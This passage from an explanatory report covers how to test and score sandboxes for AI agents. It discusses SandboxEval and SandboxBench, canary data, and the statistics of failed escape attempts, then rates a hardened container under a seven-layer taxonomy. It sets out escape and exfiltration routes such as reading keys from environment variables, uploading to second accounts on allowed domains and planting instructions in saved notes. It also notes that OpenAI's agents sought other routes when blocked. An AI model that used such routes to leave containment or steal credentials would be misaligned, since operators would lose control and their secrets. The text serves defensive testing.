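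*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 ready-made tests for Linux systems. Each is a handwritten Python program that imitates something malicious code might do. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 concern changes to files and permissions, eight try to communicate with the outside, and seven represent dangerous operations such as shutting down the machine.

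The tests ran on Dyff, an AI assessment platform that uses gVisor and blocks almost all network traffic, and every attempt to communicate with the outside failed. But the tests could read environment variables (settings that the system passes to a program), and some of these held sensitive values such as keys. The discovery prompted a review of whether the code needed them. On an ordinary research laptop, every attempt to communicate succeeded, as did the forced shutdown.

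The laptop results also serve as a control. SandboxEval counts a test as denied if the code doesn't return the expected result, so a buggy test looks the same as a successful block. An operator should first run each test somewhere unprotected to confirm that it works. For the most destructive tests, SandboxEval checks whether the code has the necessary permission instead of doing the damage, which is safer but less conclusive. The suite also doesn't try to exploit flaws in the isolation software, so a good result doesn't rule out an escape.

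Canary data can reveal leaks that nobody thought to test for. The operator plants a fake password or document that has no legitimate use and watches for it elsewhere. If someone tries the password, or the document's text turns up in outgoing traffic, data has leaked. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a thief may not have used the data yet.

Every permitted path needs its own test:

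- For an allowed service, try to upload a file to a second account. Claude Cowork's original proxy would have failed this test.
- For a writable folder, make a harmless change to each file that outside programs run automatically, and see whether one of them runs it.
- For a credential, attempt something the task doesn't require, such as deleting a dummy record.
- For output that other programs handle, include a canary and find out where it appears.
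- For saved notes, add a harmless instruction and check whether the next session follows it.

Testers should also have a capable model look for routes, since a fixed list covers only those its writers thought of. AISI's *SandboxBench* tests, among other things, whether an agent can find credentials in files, databases or a cloud provider's metadata service, which gives machines information about themselves. The container is the same at the medium and hard levels, but the medium prompt includes hints about techniques, while the hard prompt gives only the objective. The medium level is closer to an attack in which injected text tells the model where to look. In July 2026, AISI reported using frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations.

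A run of failed attempts is limited evidence. If a model makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

at 95% confidence. An agent that runs thousands of sessions could therefore still escape many times if it tried in each one. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

In an SC Media column, Karliner recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. He would also test what the agent does when its task is blocked or a tool fails, which is when OpenAI's agents began looking for other routes. Before deployment, he would require operators to show that they can revoke credentials and shut the agent down.

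### Scoring a configuration

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds' seven-layer scheme, describes the most common arrangement as a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected credentials, and calls it "a false sense of security". The platform E2B, for instance, scores the maximum of 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets from environment variables.

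Claude Code scores 3 in the taxonomy for compute isolation, files and network. Yet the taxonomy's rules cap a layer at 1 if the agent has any way to bypass it, and by default Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox with approval. The scores are probably higher because the taxonomy rates the strongest configuration a product offers. A buyer who keeps the defaults therefore gets much weaker containment than a score of 3 implies.

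The hardened container in Anthropic's deployment guide is a good worked example because the guide lists all of the container's settings. The scores below come from applying the taxonomy's tables to those settings. They are for a deployment in which the operator has set up the guide's optional proxy to restrict destinations, add credentials and log traffic.

| Layer | Setting | Strength |
|---|---|---|
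| Compute isolation | Container with a system-call filter and no special privileges | 3 |
| Resource limits | Caps on memory, processor use and number of processes | 3 |
| Files | Read-only system and project, with temporary writable space | 3 |
| Network | No direct connection; a proxy outside the container allows listed domains | 2 |
| Credentials | The proxy adds them outside the container | 4 |
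| Control over actions | None | Not addressed |
| Logging | The proxy records traffic but not commands | 1 |

The read-only system might earn 4 for files on its own, but under the taxonomy, a limit inside a container can't score higher than the container. Credentials can score higher because the proxy is outside the container. The credentials score of 4 is wrong if someone has left a file of passwords in the project folder, since read-only access is enough to steal them. Because the project is read-only, the agent could review the developer's code but not fix her failing test.

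Under the taxonomy's thresholds, this container addresses data theft, escape, resource exhaustion and movement to other systems. It only partly addresses supply-chain attacks, destructive actions and changes that outlast the sandbox.

One of these results depends on the taxonomy's score of 3 for a container with a system-call filter. However, its scoring instructions elsewhere give a container 2 unless there is evidence of gVisor or something stronger. With a 2, the container would only partly address escape. The scale also gives every microVM a 4 and gVisor a 3, although gVisor exposed fewer risky kernel features than any microVM product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured.

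The result for data theft is also too favorable, because the agent can still send data to any account on an allowed domain. Cowork's original design would probably have qualified too.

The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* project's testing program, ast-probe, runs inside a sandbox and produces scores from what it finds, so an operator can use it to notice configuration changes. According to the taxonomy, ast-probe may mistake a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel for no isolation, and it can't assess credentials if there are none to find. It also can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox, so an operator has to test separately whether an alarm reaches someone who can stop the agent.
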